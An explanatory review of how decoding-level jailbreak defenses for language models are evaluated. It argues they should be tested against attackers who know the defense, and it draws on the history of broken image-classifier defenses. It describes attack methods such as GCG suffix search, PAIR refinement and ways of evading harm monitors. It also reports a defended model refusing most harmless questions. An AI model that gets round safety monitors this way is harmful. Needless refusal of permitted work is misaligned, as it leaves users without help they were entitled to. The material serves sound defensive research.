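# Are Inference-Time Safety Defenses Tested Against Attackers Who Know the Defense?

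## How text is generated, attacked and defended

A decoding-level defense is a safety measure that changes, filters or stops a language model's output while the model is generating it. Developers add these defenses because training a model to refuse dangerous requests has never fully worked. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its developers trained or configured it to refuse. Judging these defenses requires some knowledge of how a model chooses its words and how researchers find and count jailbreaks.

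### How a model picks the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them, being the next one. A decoding method uses those probabilities to choose a token, the program appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the token after that. This repeats until the method chooses a special end-of-text token or the output reaches a length limit.

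Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is", and the only likely next tokens are "very" with probability 0.50, "cold" with 0.30, "fine" with 0.15 and "purple" with 0.05. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, "very". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "purple" one time in twenty. Top-k decoding keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from those. With k = 2, "very" gets 0.50/0.80 = 0.625, "cold" gets 0.375, and "purple" cannot occur. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling instead keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would keep three tokens here. Most systems also have a temperature setting T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. At T = 0.5, the probability of "very" rises from 0.50 to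 about 0.68. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

Beam search looks further ahead. It keeps several partial texts (the beams) going at once, extends each by a token, and retains the ones with the highest total probability. With two beams, "very" and "cold" both survive the first step. The likeliest second tokens then give:

| First token | Second token | Probability of the pair |
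|---|---|---|
| "very" (0.50) | "warm" (0.40) | 0.200 |
| "very" (0.50) | "wet" (0.35) | 0.175 |
| "cold" (0.30) | full stop (0.80) | 0.240 |
| "cold" (0.30) | "and" (0.20) | 0.060 |

Beam search keeps "cold." and "very warm". Greedy decoding could reach at most 0.200 after choosing "very". Beam search already discards improbable candidates at every step, so it is a natural place to add a safety filter that discards risky ones too.

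*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) reports that conversational systems no longer use beam search, because the most probable text tends to be short, bland and repetitive. They normally sample with a temperature and top-p instead. An operator who wanted a defense built on beam search would therefore have to switch back to it.

When a model samples its answers, a refusal on one try does not guarantee a refusal on the next. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from Meta, 100 times each, with no jailbreak and at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. One of their judges, a second language model, had scored none of these requests as a success in the main benchmark. Over 100 tries, it judged at least one answer harmful for half of the requests, though some of the responses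 were incoherent or unrelated.

### Counting successes

Researchers sum up an attack in one number, the attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful requests for which the attacker obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues give,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{some attempt } t \le K \text{ has } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

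where n is the number of requests, K the number of attempts allowed on each, q_i a request, y_it the model's answer to it on attempt t, and J the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

An attack is more likely to succeed at least once as the number of attempts, K, grows. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of K attempts works is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^K, which is about 60% for 90 attempts. Papers disagree on whether to count success this way. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three measures that are all called attack success rate (ASR): the average over attempts, success on any of N attempts, and success with any of several variants of the attack.

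The choice of judge can matter even more. The crudest judges search for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a success. Others are classifiers trained for the job, or general chat models with written grading instructions. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, keyword matching gave a mean ASR of 96.0% across three models, while a chat model grading the answers for specificity and convincingness gave 2.7%. The answers from one of the three models explain much of the gap. In 31 of 50 cases, it had only translated the request back into English, so its answer contained neither a refusal nor any help.

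Even the better judges can be far off when checked against human labels. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 model outputs. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 and caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Missed answers deserve more attention than they get in discussions of defenses, because a defense that stopped nothing would appear to stop more than 90% of harmful answers if judged by the chat model that caught 6%.

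Judges can also mark harmless answers as harmful, which makes attacks look more successful than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that four open models gave to harmful requests, most of them under attack. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. Much of the measured success of some attacks, particularly those that sample thousands of answers and keep the worst, came from the judge's false alarms. People labeled only answers that one automated judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample leans toward hard cases and "coin flip" probably overstates the problem for ordinary outputs. Even so, the results leave little reason to trust a small difference in ASR between two papers.

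The harmful requests usually come from shared lists, two of which appear in nearly every paper on the subject. One is AdvBench, which dates from 2023. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as 500 harmful strings, which the attacker must get the model to reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful instructions, which the model need only make a reasonable attempt to follow. Later work mostly uses the instructions. Because the list contains many near-duplicates, Nguyen and colleagues used a reduced set of 50.

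Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) followed with *HarmBench* to make attacks and defenses comparable across papers, having found at least nine incompatible evaluation set-ups in earlier work. The benchmark has 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 involving images, and a trained classifier is the standard judge for most of them. It also fixes the length of the model's answers at 512 tokens, because that setting could shift earlier ASR figures by up to 30%. Its ASR is the share of test cases that work under greedy decoding, so it doesn't measure what an attacker could gain by asking again. Both benchmarks list the behaviors an attacker wants from the model, but the attack has to supply the jailbreak.

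### Two attacks from 2023

Two automated attacks have become the standard ones to test against.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) comes from the same paper as AdvBench. It requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can see the model's weights and internal values. The attack searches for a suffix, usually gibberish to a human reader, to add to a harmful request. The search tries to maximize the probability that the model's answer opens with an affirmative phrase, on the theory that a model that starts by agreeing will tend to continue. It usually runs for 500 steps with 512 queries each, about 256,000 queries in all, to produce a 20-token suffix. Zou and colleagues reported success on 99% of individual harmful behaviors for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and 56% for Llama 2-7B. Suffixes optimized only on open models also worked on closed ones. Trying several suffixes in turn succeeded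 on 86.6% of behaviors for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but only 2.1% for Claude 2.

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR, needs only black-box access, meaning the attacker can send requests and read the answers. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), Chao, Robey and colleagues used a second language model as the attacker. After each refusal, this model receives the answer and a judge's score, then rewrites the request. The resulting requests are fluent prose, unlike GCG suffixes. The standard budget is 30 parallel conversations of up to three rounds, so at most 90 queries per request. Chao and colleagues reported success on 88% of behaviors for Vicuna-13B, 48% for GPT-4 and 4% for Llama 2.

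Other studies often get very different numbers. Chao and colleagues got only 2% when they ran GCG on Llama 2 with different requests and a different judge. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) reports GCG success rates of 0.19% on Llama 2-7B and zero on Vicuna-7B, although the original paper had a nearly perfect score on the Vicuna family. Nguyen and colleagues measured PAIR on Llama 2 at 88% or 8%, depending on the judge. These studies differ in model versions, settings and requests, and it is hard to say which difference explains the gaps. But a GCG run that scores zero on an unprotected model cannot show whether a defense works, because there are no successful attacks for it to stop.

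GCG and PAIR are old by the field's standards, as are the models their inventors broke, but researchers still use the two attacks as the default test. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a new defense with GCG, PAIR and AdvBench. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes both among the twelve attacks it runs on HarmBench behaviors.

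### Where a defense can act

A developer can intervene at four points, including the input and training. At the input, a program can paraphrase the request, prepend a reminder of the rules, or reject text so improbable that it looks like a GCG suffix. Rejecting improbable text does little against PAIR, whose requests read like normal English. In training, developers can fine-tune the model on refusals or known attacks, or use circuit breakers, which train the model to scramble its internal states when it starts to produce harmful text.

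A separate classifier can check the model's finished output before the user sees it. Mazeika and colleagues called filtering the most widely used defense in production as of 2024, but noted that a jailbroken model can evade an output filter by writing its answer in code that the filter does not recognize. Output filtering also delays the response, because the classifier cannot run until the answer is complete.

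Decoding-level defenses act while the model is generating its answer. The argument for them is that a jailbreak can disguise the request more easily than the answer, which must eventually contain the harmful material for the attack to succeed. Liu and colleagues found some support for this in the models' internal states, where jailbreak prompts looked similar to harmless ones, but the answers became more like harmful content as generation continued.

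The boundaries between types of defense are loose. Lee and colleagues present their method as an alternative to decoding-level defenses, yet it uses the probabilities at the first decoding step to make a single decision before the model writes anything. Other defenses work during decoding but need preparation in training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, describes one such defense and supplies two of the three mechanisms that matter most here.

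- Beam filtering keeps several candidate texts going, as beam search does, and drops the riskiest before ranking the rest by probability.
- Tag steering relies on a harm tag, a special token that the model has learned to associate with harmful text, and steers generation away from continuations that make the tag likely; *Safety Pretraining* combines it with beam filtering in a method named safe beam search, or SafeBeam.
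- An output short-circuit ends generation, usually with a stock refusal, when a tag or monitor signals harm; Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, record this as a separate outcome when they grade answers to harmless requests.

They need that category because every one of these mechanisms can misfire. Over-refusal, which means refusing or cutting off harmless requests, can be severe. Lee and colleagues tested SafeDecoding, an earlier defense that shifts token probabilities toward those of a safety-trained expert model, on 500 harmless exam questions. Llama 2-7B refused 393 of them with the defense and 1 without it. The exact figure may overstate the problem, since Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method and counted refusals by keyword. Still, a model that refuses most requests can easily get a low ASR, so ASR means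 little without the refusal rate on harmless requests.

A low ASR can also come from a weak attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, object that most papers test defenses for language models in one of two ways. Some use a static attack set, a fixed list of attack prompts collected before the defense was built or tested. Others run a generic optimization attack such as GCG, whose objective takes no account of the defense. GCG optimizes for an affirmative opening, not for keeping the probability of a harm tag low or avoiding triggering a monitor over the next three hundred tokens. An attacker who had read the description of the defense could optimize for both. Have researchers tested decoding-level defenses against that attacker, and how much of the protection remained?

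## What it means for an attacker to know the defense

The term "adaptive attack" comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the model mislabels it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that is built after the defender has completely specified the defense, uses knowledge of that defense, and is limited only by the threat model. A threat model states the attacker's knowledge, access, resources and goals. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines adaptive attacks more briefly as those "specifically designed to target a given defense".

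The order of events matters because defenders change their defenses to stop attacks that succeed. Each change makes a new defense, and rerunning the old attack is a poor test of it. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to scoring a model on its test data.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) applied the definition to language models in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. An attack on a model M protected by a defense D is adaptive only if its method depends on D, and not on M alone. Their attack on Llama-2-Chat-7B, which combined a hand-written template with a random search for a suffix, eventually succeeded on all 50 harmful requests. The same method did not work directly when SmoothLLM protected the model. SmoothLLM is a defense that runs several randomly altered copies of each request and goes with the majority of the answers.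 They concluded that SmoothLLM would need a new adaptive attack, and left that to others.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, insist that an attack refutes a defense only if it stays within the threat model, meaning the conditions the defender stated. If a developer claims protection only while the weights are hidden, an attack that reads the weights may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute the claim. If the developer states no conditions, no experiment can contradict the claim.

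### Knowledge, access and budget

Researchers often use a single label for both what an attacker knows and what the attacker can access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes the usual scale, which runs from white-box through gray-box and black-box to no-box. Athalye and colleagues had already complained that papers used these terms with slightly different meanings. They preferred to list what a defender might reveal or withhold: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, any random choices made at run time, and whether the attacker can send queries and what those queries return.

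How much an attacker knows about a defense is separate from how much access they have to the system. Someone can download an open model and run GCG on its weights without knowing that a chatbot built on that model filters its output. Someone else can read the paper that describes the filter but be able to attack it only through a chat window.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tests programs that detect doctored images against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters. Against a decoding-level defense that checks for a harm tag, a zero-knowledge attacker would run GCG without accounting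 for the defense. A limited-knowledge attacker would train a similar tagged model and attack that. A perfect-knowledge attacker could compute the tag's probability and search for requests that keep it low.

They also worked out when the middle case is worth testing. If an attacker who is unaware of the detector gets through, the defense has failed. If an attacker who knows the detector's parameters can't get through, one without them shouldn't either. So a limited-knowledge test is informative only when the unaware attacker fails and the attacker who knows the parameters succeeds.

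This reasoning assumes that the perfect-knowledge attack was competent. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beware the Black-Box* that some defenses stop a gradient-based attack but not a black-box attack, which needs no gradients. An attacker with full access can run both, so a serious test includes both. Carlini and colleagues later called the zero-knowledge test a bare minimum. They report that Carlini and Wagner regretted not saying so explicitly in the 2017 paper and discouraged others from citing it in support of such a weak test.

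The attacker's computing budget is a separate matter. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computation, arguing that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues apply the same standard to language models, and would not consider a defense computationally hard to break if a cluster of GPUs could overcome it in a day. Experiments still need some limit on computation, and recent papers set very different ones.

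*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests defenses that rewrite the request or review the finished answer. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses deceptive pop-ups to hijack web agents, which are models that operate websites for a user. *AttriGuard* (2026) and *RATION* (2026) each propose a defense for AI agents and include attacks on it.

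| Attack | Knowledge of the defense | Feedback after each try | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayoumi and colleagues | Only what the replies reveal | The reply and a judge's verdict | 10 attempts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mechanism, prompts and decision rules, but no weights | The defense's explanations, or the agent's responses and actions | 10 rounds |
| *AttriGuard* | A written description | Blocked actions and some decision signals | 200 runs |
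| *RATION*, fixed attack | Enough to tailor a prompt by hand | None | 1 prompt |
| *RATION*, iterative attacks | How the defense works | The agent's actions and the defense's interventions | 200 runs |

All four papers describe their tests as adaptive, but the attacker in Bayoumi and colleagues' paper doesn't know the defense and only gets repeated tries with feedback. The attack in *RATION* uses knowledge of the defense but is fixed, so it can't be revised after a failed try. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a study of attacks on models that grade other models' answers, lists knowing the defense and reacting to replies as separate things it did not test.

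### Attacks that fall short of the definition

A static attack set cannot be adaptive, because its prompts were written before the defense or without regard to it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses publicly available jailbreaks to test defenses that screen or alter the request, and it is unusually open in calling its attacker non-adaptive. It argues that a defense that fails against off-the-shelf attacks can hardly claim to be strong against tailored ones. That is a good argument for trusting the failures, but it gives no reason to think that a defense that passes would withstand a tailored attack.

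Reusing an old adaptive attack doesn't help much either. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often borrow an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how to change it for the new one.

In a transfer attack, the attacker develops a jailbreak on one model and sends it to another, usually without taking the defense into account. But if the attacker builds a copy of the defense, breaks the copy and uses the same jailbreak on the original, the attack is adaptive because it relies on knowledge of the design. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, confirmed that information about the attacked model greatly helps attackers, and suggested that transferring attacks may be easier than researchers had thought.

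GCG is harder to classify when a researcher runs it directly on the defended model with its objective unchanged. The attacker has white-box access, and if the defense changes the model's weights, the search even runs through the defense and will produce different suffixes than it would on an unprotected model. Andriushchenko and colleagues still classify GCG as non-adaptive, which seems right because the researcher would have followed the same procedure whatever the defense was. Against a decoding-level defense, GCG would become adaptive if the researcher read how the monitor works and added a term for evading it. Tramèr and colleagues did find that their simple attacks beat the more complicated ones in the original papers, so a researcher could conceivably study a defense and conclude that the standard objective is already the best choice, but should then explain why.

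PAIR changes its request after every refusal, so it is adaptive in the everyday sense, but it starts out knowing nothing about the defense. Reacting to refusals may also contribute little. Bayoumi and colleagues ran a PAIR-style attacker on 100 harmful behaviors against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, behind a defense that hardened the request and checked the answer. Fixed benchmark prompts succeeded on 11 behaviors. With ten tries, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it learned only that each try had failed. Most of the gain over the fixed prompts therefore came from trying again, and the further gain from reading the replies was not statistically significant.

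It's easy to make such an attacker adaptive by putting a description of the defense in its instructions. Nasr and colleagues did roughly this when they gave one of their attacker models the methodology section of each defense's paper.

A person who knows only that some filter exists knows less than even the limited-knowledge attacker. Nasr and colleagues ran a red-teaming contest without telling participants that defenses might be present. They count it as an adaptive attack, but it didn't meet the 2018 definition, at least at the start. A skilled person can learn a good deal about a filter from what it blocks, and at some point that becomes knowledge of the defense. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of the defense in future tests.

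What the attacker knew about the defense matters mainly when an attack fails and a developer wants to cite the failure as evidence of safety. If the attack succeeds, the answer is harmful regardless of how the attacker got it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The case for testing with informed attackers goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so long as the key is secret. Carlini and colleagues make this the guiding principle for threat models in machine learning. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that testing a defense against attackers who know less than this has limited value.

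A developer should test a defense as though the attacker had read its specification if four premises hold. First, people will try to defeat the defense, as they clearly do with jailbreaks. Second, some of them will learn the design, since a developer can't count on keeping it from all of them. Third, the design is hard to replace. A cipher clerk can change a key in minutes, but a company whose monitoring method has leaked may have to train a new monitor. Fourth, a security test should measure protection against the best attacker that the threat model allows. As Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

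The principle still allows the defender a small secret, according to Carlini and colleagues, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by sending queries. Fresh random numbers for each answer qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Some parts of decoding-level defenses don't fit this standard neatly. An operator can easily change the threshold at which a monitor stops the output, but an attacker who sees which answers get cut off can estimate the new one. A trained monitor's weights may be harder to extract and are certainly harder to replace. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026), which proposes a defense made of two analyst models and a judge, assumes that the attacker knows this structure but not the models' private instructions. That assumption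 is reasonable if attackers can't get the models to reveal the instructions, since instructions are easy to rewrite.

### The secrecy objection

A provider could reply that its attackers will not know the design. Most people who attack a commercial chatbot see only its answers, and the company can change its safeguards without telling anyone. On this view, an attacker with the full specification is unrealistic, and testing against one makes useful defenses look worthless. Athalye and colleagues noted a similar point after breaking an image defense that rebuilds each picture from patches of clean ones. Prompted by correspondence with its inventors, they wrote that the defense may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the exact process.

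Operators often can't rely on secrecy for the defenses at issue here, because researchers have published the designs, sometimes with code, and any attacker can look them up. Unpublished designs can leak through staff, contractors or documents, and a company may not find out.

Attackers can also infer a defense's design by probing it. In an attack on image classifiers described by Mahmood and colleagues, the attacker sends pictures to the defended model, records its labels, trains a copy on them, and then attacks the copy with full access. They call this an adaptive black-box attack, which is another use of the word "adaptive". Against a text model, an attacker could similarly send many requests, note where the answers stop, and train a stand-in for the monitor. Sometimes attackers can succeed without this effort. Against MELON, a defense for AI agents that relies partly on a hidden prompt,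 a search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of the defense and 95% with it.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the defense. Even published designs take a lot of work to check. Carlini and colleagues report that in the 2018 study of broken image defenses, rebuilding the defenses took five times longer than testing the rebuilt versions. When the design is secret, independent researchers can try attacks through the chat window, but if those fail, they can't tell whether the defense is strong or they haven't understood it.

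The objection has some force. The MELON result suggests that attackers do worse when they don't know the defense, and a provider has no duty to publish its thresholds. These are reasons to keep details private after testing and to report results against an uninformed attacker separately, but they don't excuse a developer from testing against an informed one.

### Counting tries and combining attacks

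An attacker who knows nothing about the defense can still succeed by trying repeatedly. If each try at a harmful request has an independent 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 tries and about 87% after 100. So a developer could truthfully report that a defense stops 98% of attempts, even though an attacker who makes 100 attempts will probably succeed unless rate limits or account bans stop them first.

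The 87% figure holds only if every request is equally hard. If 2% of requests worked every time and the rest never did, the average success rate per try would still be 2%, but 100 tries would succeed on only 2% of requests. Real requests fall between these two cases. In the experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues, fixed prompts succeeded on 33 of 100 behaviors when Qwen had no defense. Ten independent tries at that rate would succeed on about 98, but their attacker with hidden replies succeeded on 70, presumably because some behaviors are much harder to elicit than others. The average success rate per try is therefore not enough to predict what a persistent attacker would achieve. The developer has to run the repeated tries and report the success rate at several budgets.

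Similar care is needed when a developer tries several attacks. Say that attack A succeeds on one half of the requests and attack B on the other half. Scored separately, each has an ASR of 50%, and a paper might report 50% as the worst case. But an attacker can use both, and will then succeed on every request. If s(a, i) is 1 when attack a obtains a harmful answer to request i and 0 otherwise, the two ways of scoring n requests are

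$$\text{best single attack} = \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a,i), \qquad \text{best attack per request} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a s(a,i).$$

The second figure can never be lower than the first. If A and B had succeeded on the same half, both figures would be 50%, and a reader who sees only the separate averages can't tell these situations apart. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues both recommend scoring by the best attack on each example. Carlini and colleagues add that for images, this is often very close to the result of the strongest single attack. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues shows a wider gap for language models. The best participant who attempted all 29 scenarios succeeded on 75% of them, but each scenario had at least one participant who succeeded.

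A combined score reflects the tries of every attack it includes, so a fair report gives the total number. The judge's mistakes also accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, 100 tries against a defense that stops everything will produce an apparent ASR of 87%. Nasr and colleagues guarded against this by checking their successful attacks by hand.

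## How defenses of image classifiers were broken, and the testing rules that followed

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. With images, the attacker may usually change each pixel by no more than a small amount ε, so that a person still sees the same picture. Most of the experiments here use two small datasets: MNIST, which has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 color images of ten kinds of object. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, about 3% of the range between black and full brightness. The attacker finds the alteration using gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to each pixel would increase the model's error. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

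$$x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big)$$

where x_k is the current image, y its correct label, L a loss that measures how wrong the model is, η the step size, and P an operation that pulls any pixel that has moved too far back within the limit. Researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. A high robust accuracy, like a low ASR, may only mean that the attack was weak.

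### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed one of the first defenses to attract wide attention. They trained a network with its scores divided by a large number, called the temperature, which makes its probabilities less extreme. The network might rate a digit as 80% likely to be a seven and 20% likely to be a one. They used these probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same temperature, then ran that network at a temperature of 1. Their attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

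Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the attack had failed. A network trained at T = 100 learns to make its scores roughly 100 times larger to compensate for the division, and the scores stay that large when the network is run at T = 1. In a network with two classes, if the right class's score leads by 5, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.7%, and its gradient is large enough for the attack to follow. If the lead is 500, the probability is about 10^−217, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, along with the gradient. Adversarial examples still exist, but the attack has no gradient to guide it towards them.

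Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T before computing the gradient and made two other small changes. Their attack then produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images when the network had no defense.

That same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign attack. That attack takes a single step and does not account for distillation, so the result added little evidence that the defense worked. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then introduced three stronger attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defense and proposed a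 variant.

### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In a 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the idea. An attacker facing a detector must get the wrong output without being detected, much like an attacker facing a monitor on a language model.

Six of the ten defenses were much less effective than their papers reported, even against attacks that did not take the defense into account. A detector by Metzen and colleagues, which examined the classifier's internal values, caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

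To attack a detector deliberately, they merged it with the classifier into one function that had an extra class for "adversarial". If Z_F(x)_i is the classifier's score for class i out of N, and Z_D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image, the merged function is

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

The extra class gets the highest score when the detector flags an image, and otherwise the classifier's choice does. An attack that makes G choose a particular wrong class among the first N therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. A detector by Gong and colleagues was 98% accurate on MNIST against an attacker who ignored it. The attack on G succeeded every time, and the average distance between the original and altered images rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

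A detector by Feinman and colleagues runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejects an image if the answers vary. The merged function failed against it, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. This attack met the 2018 definition of adaptive, so a researcher who stopped there could have reported that the defense had survived an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack failed because the detector's uncertainty score varied too widely in size for gradient descent to handle. They switched to an objective that added up the ordinary losses of several fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the images needed about five times as much alteration, though still too little for a person to notice. They considered this the only detector of the ten they had not completely broken.

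### Thirteen defenses that had passed peer review

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then studied thirteen defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. Using existing attack techniques, they reduced the accuracy of every defense to well below what its paper had claimed. They say that almost all the original papers included adaptive attacks, although they mention no such analysis in their own case notes for three of them.

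One of the thirteen, by Roth and colleagues (2019), detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to the image. It measures how far the predicted class leads each other class in score, with and without the noise, and rejects the image if a lead drops too much. Suppose that it rejects any drop above 3. Some made-up scores show how it would treat different images:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
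|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Altered by PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Altered as little as possible | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 |

PGD keeps altering the image after it has fooled the classifier, which makes the classifier unnaturally confident. An attack that alters the image as little as possible stops at the boundary between two classes, where noise can easily return the image to its original class. Roth and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise, but it still maximized confidence, and that was enough for the defense to detect it.

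Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal. They picked an ordinary image x_t of another class and altered the original until its scores z matched those of x_t, minimizing

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

The classifier was then as confident about the altered image as about a normal picture. The altered images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them, or 10% in a more elaborate version of the defense. When the attack also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none. The original paper had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

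Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2020) tested their defense so carefully that Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. The defense has a classifier and a detector for each class, and it accepts the classifier's answer only if the detector for that class gives the image a high enough score. Yin and colleagues' adaptive attack fooled the classifier, then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was highest. If the classifier called a dog a cat, the attack might use its limited changes to the image to raise the horse detector's score, even though the defense would check only the cat detector.

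The new attack chose one wrong class in advance, altered the image until the classifier gave that answer, and then raised the score of that class's detector. It tried every wrong class in turn and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In a second version of the defense, where the detectors also choose the class, it fell from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered robust accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so Tramèr and colleagues doubted that they could reduce it much further. The defense retained some robustness, but much less than its inventors had measured.

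### The 2019 guidelines

By then, Carlini and colleagues had written a checklist based on the mistakes they knew of. They included each rule because it would have exposed the flaw in at least one published evaluation.

| Rule | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defense, with an objective that suits it | The attack ignores a component or pursues the wrong goal |
| Remove the limit on alteration and check that the attack always succeeds | The attack has a bug or is following useless gradients |
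| Double the number of steps and check that the result stays the same | The attack stopped too early |
| Add attacks that use no gradients, and attacks built on similar models | The defense hides the gradients but not the adversarial examples |
| Fix the defense's random choices, attack it, then restore them | The attack fails for some reason other than the randomness |
| Use attacks that played no part in training | The defense has learned to stop one attack only |
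| Report accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the trade-off at different rejection thresholds | The defense looks strong because it rejects too much |
| Try any new attack on a model known to be weak | The attack never works on anything |
| Release the code and the trained model | Outsiders cannot find errors that the paper leaves out |

Two of the thirteen defenses show how much these checks can matter. For one of them, Verma and Swami (2019) reported accuracy of nearly 40% even when the attacker could change every pixel by half the full range. A change that large can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. They took the downward slope of their accuracy curve as evidence that the defense was genuine, but the curve never fell to the level of guessing, which meant that the attack was failing. With a working attack, Tramèr and colleagues cut accuracy under the ordinary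 limit on pixel changes from 57% to below 5%.

Pang and colleagues (2019) ran PGD for only ten steps against a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, and reported 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack brought it to zero. Most of the drop came from changing PGD's settings, which required no new insight into the defense.

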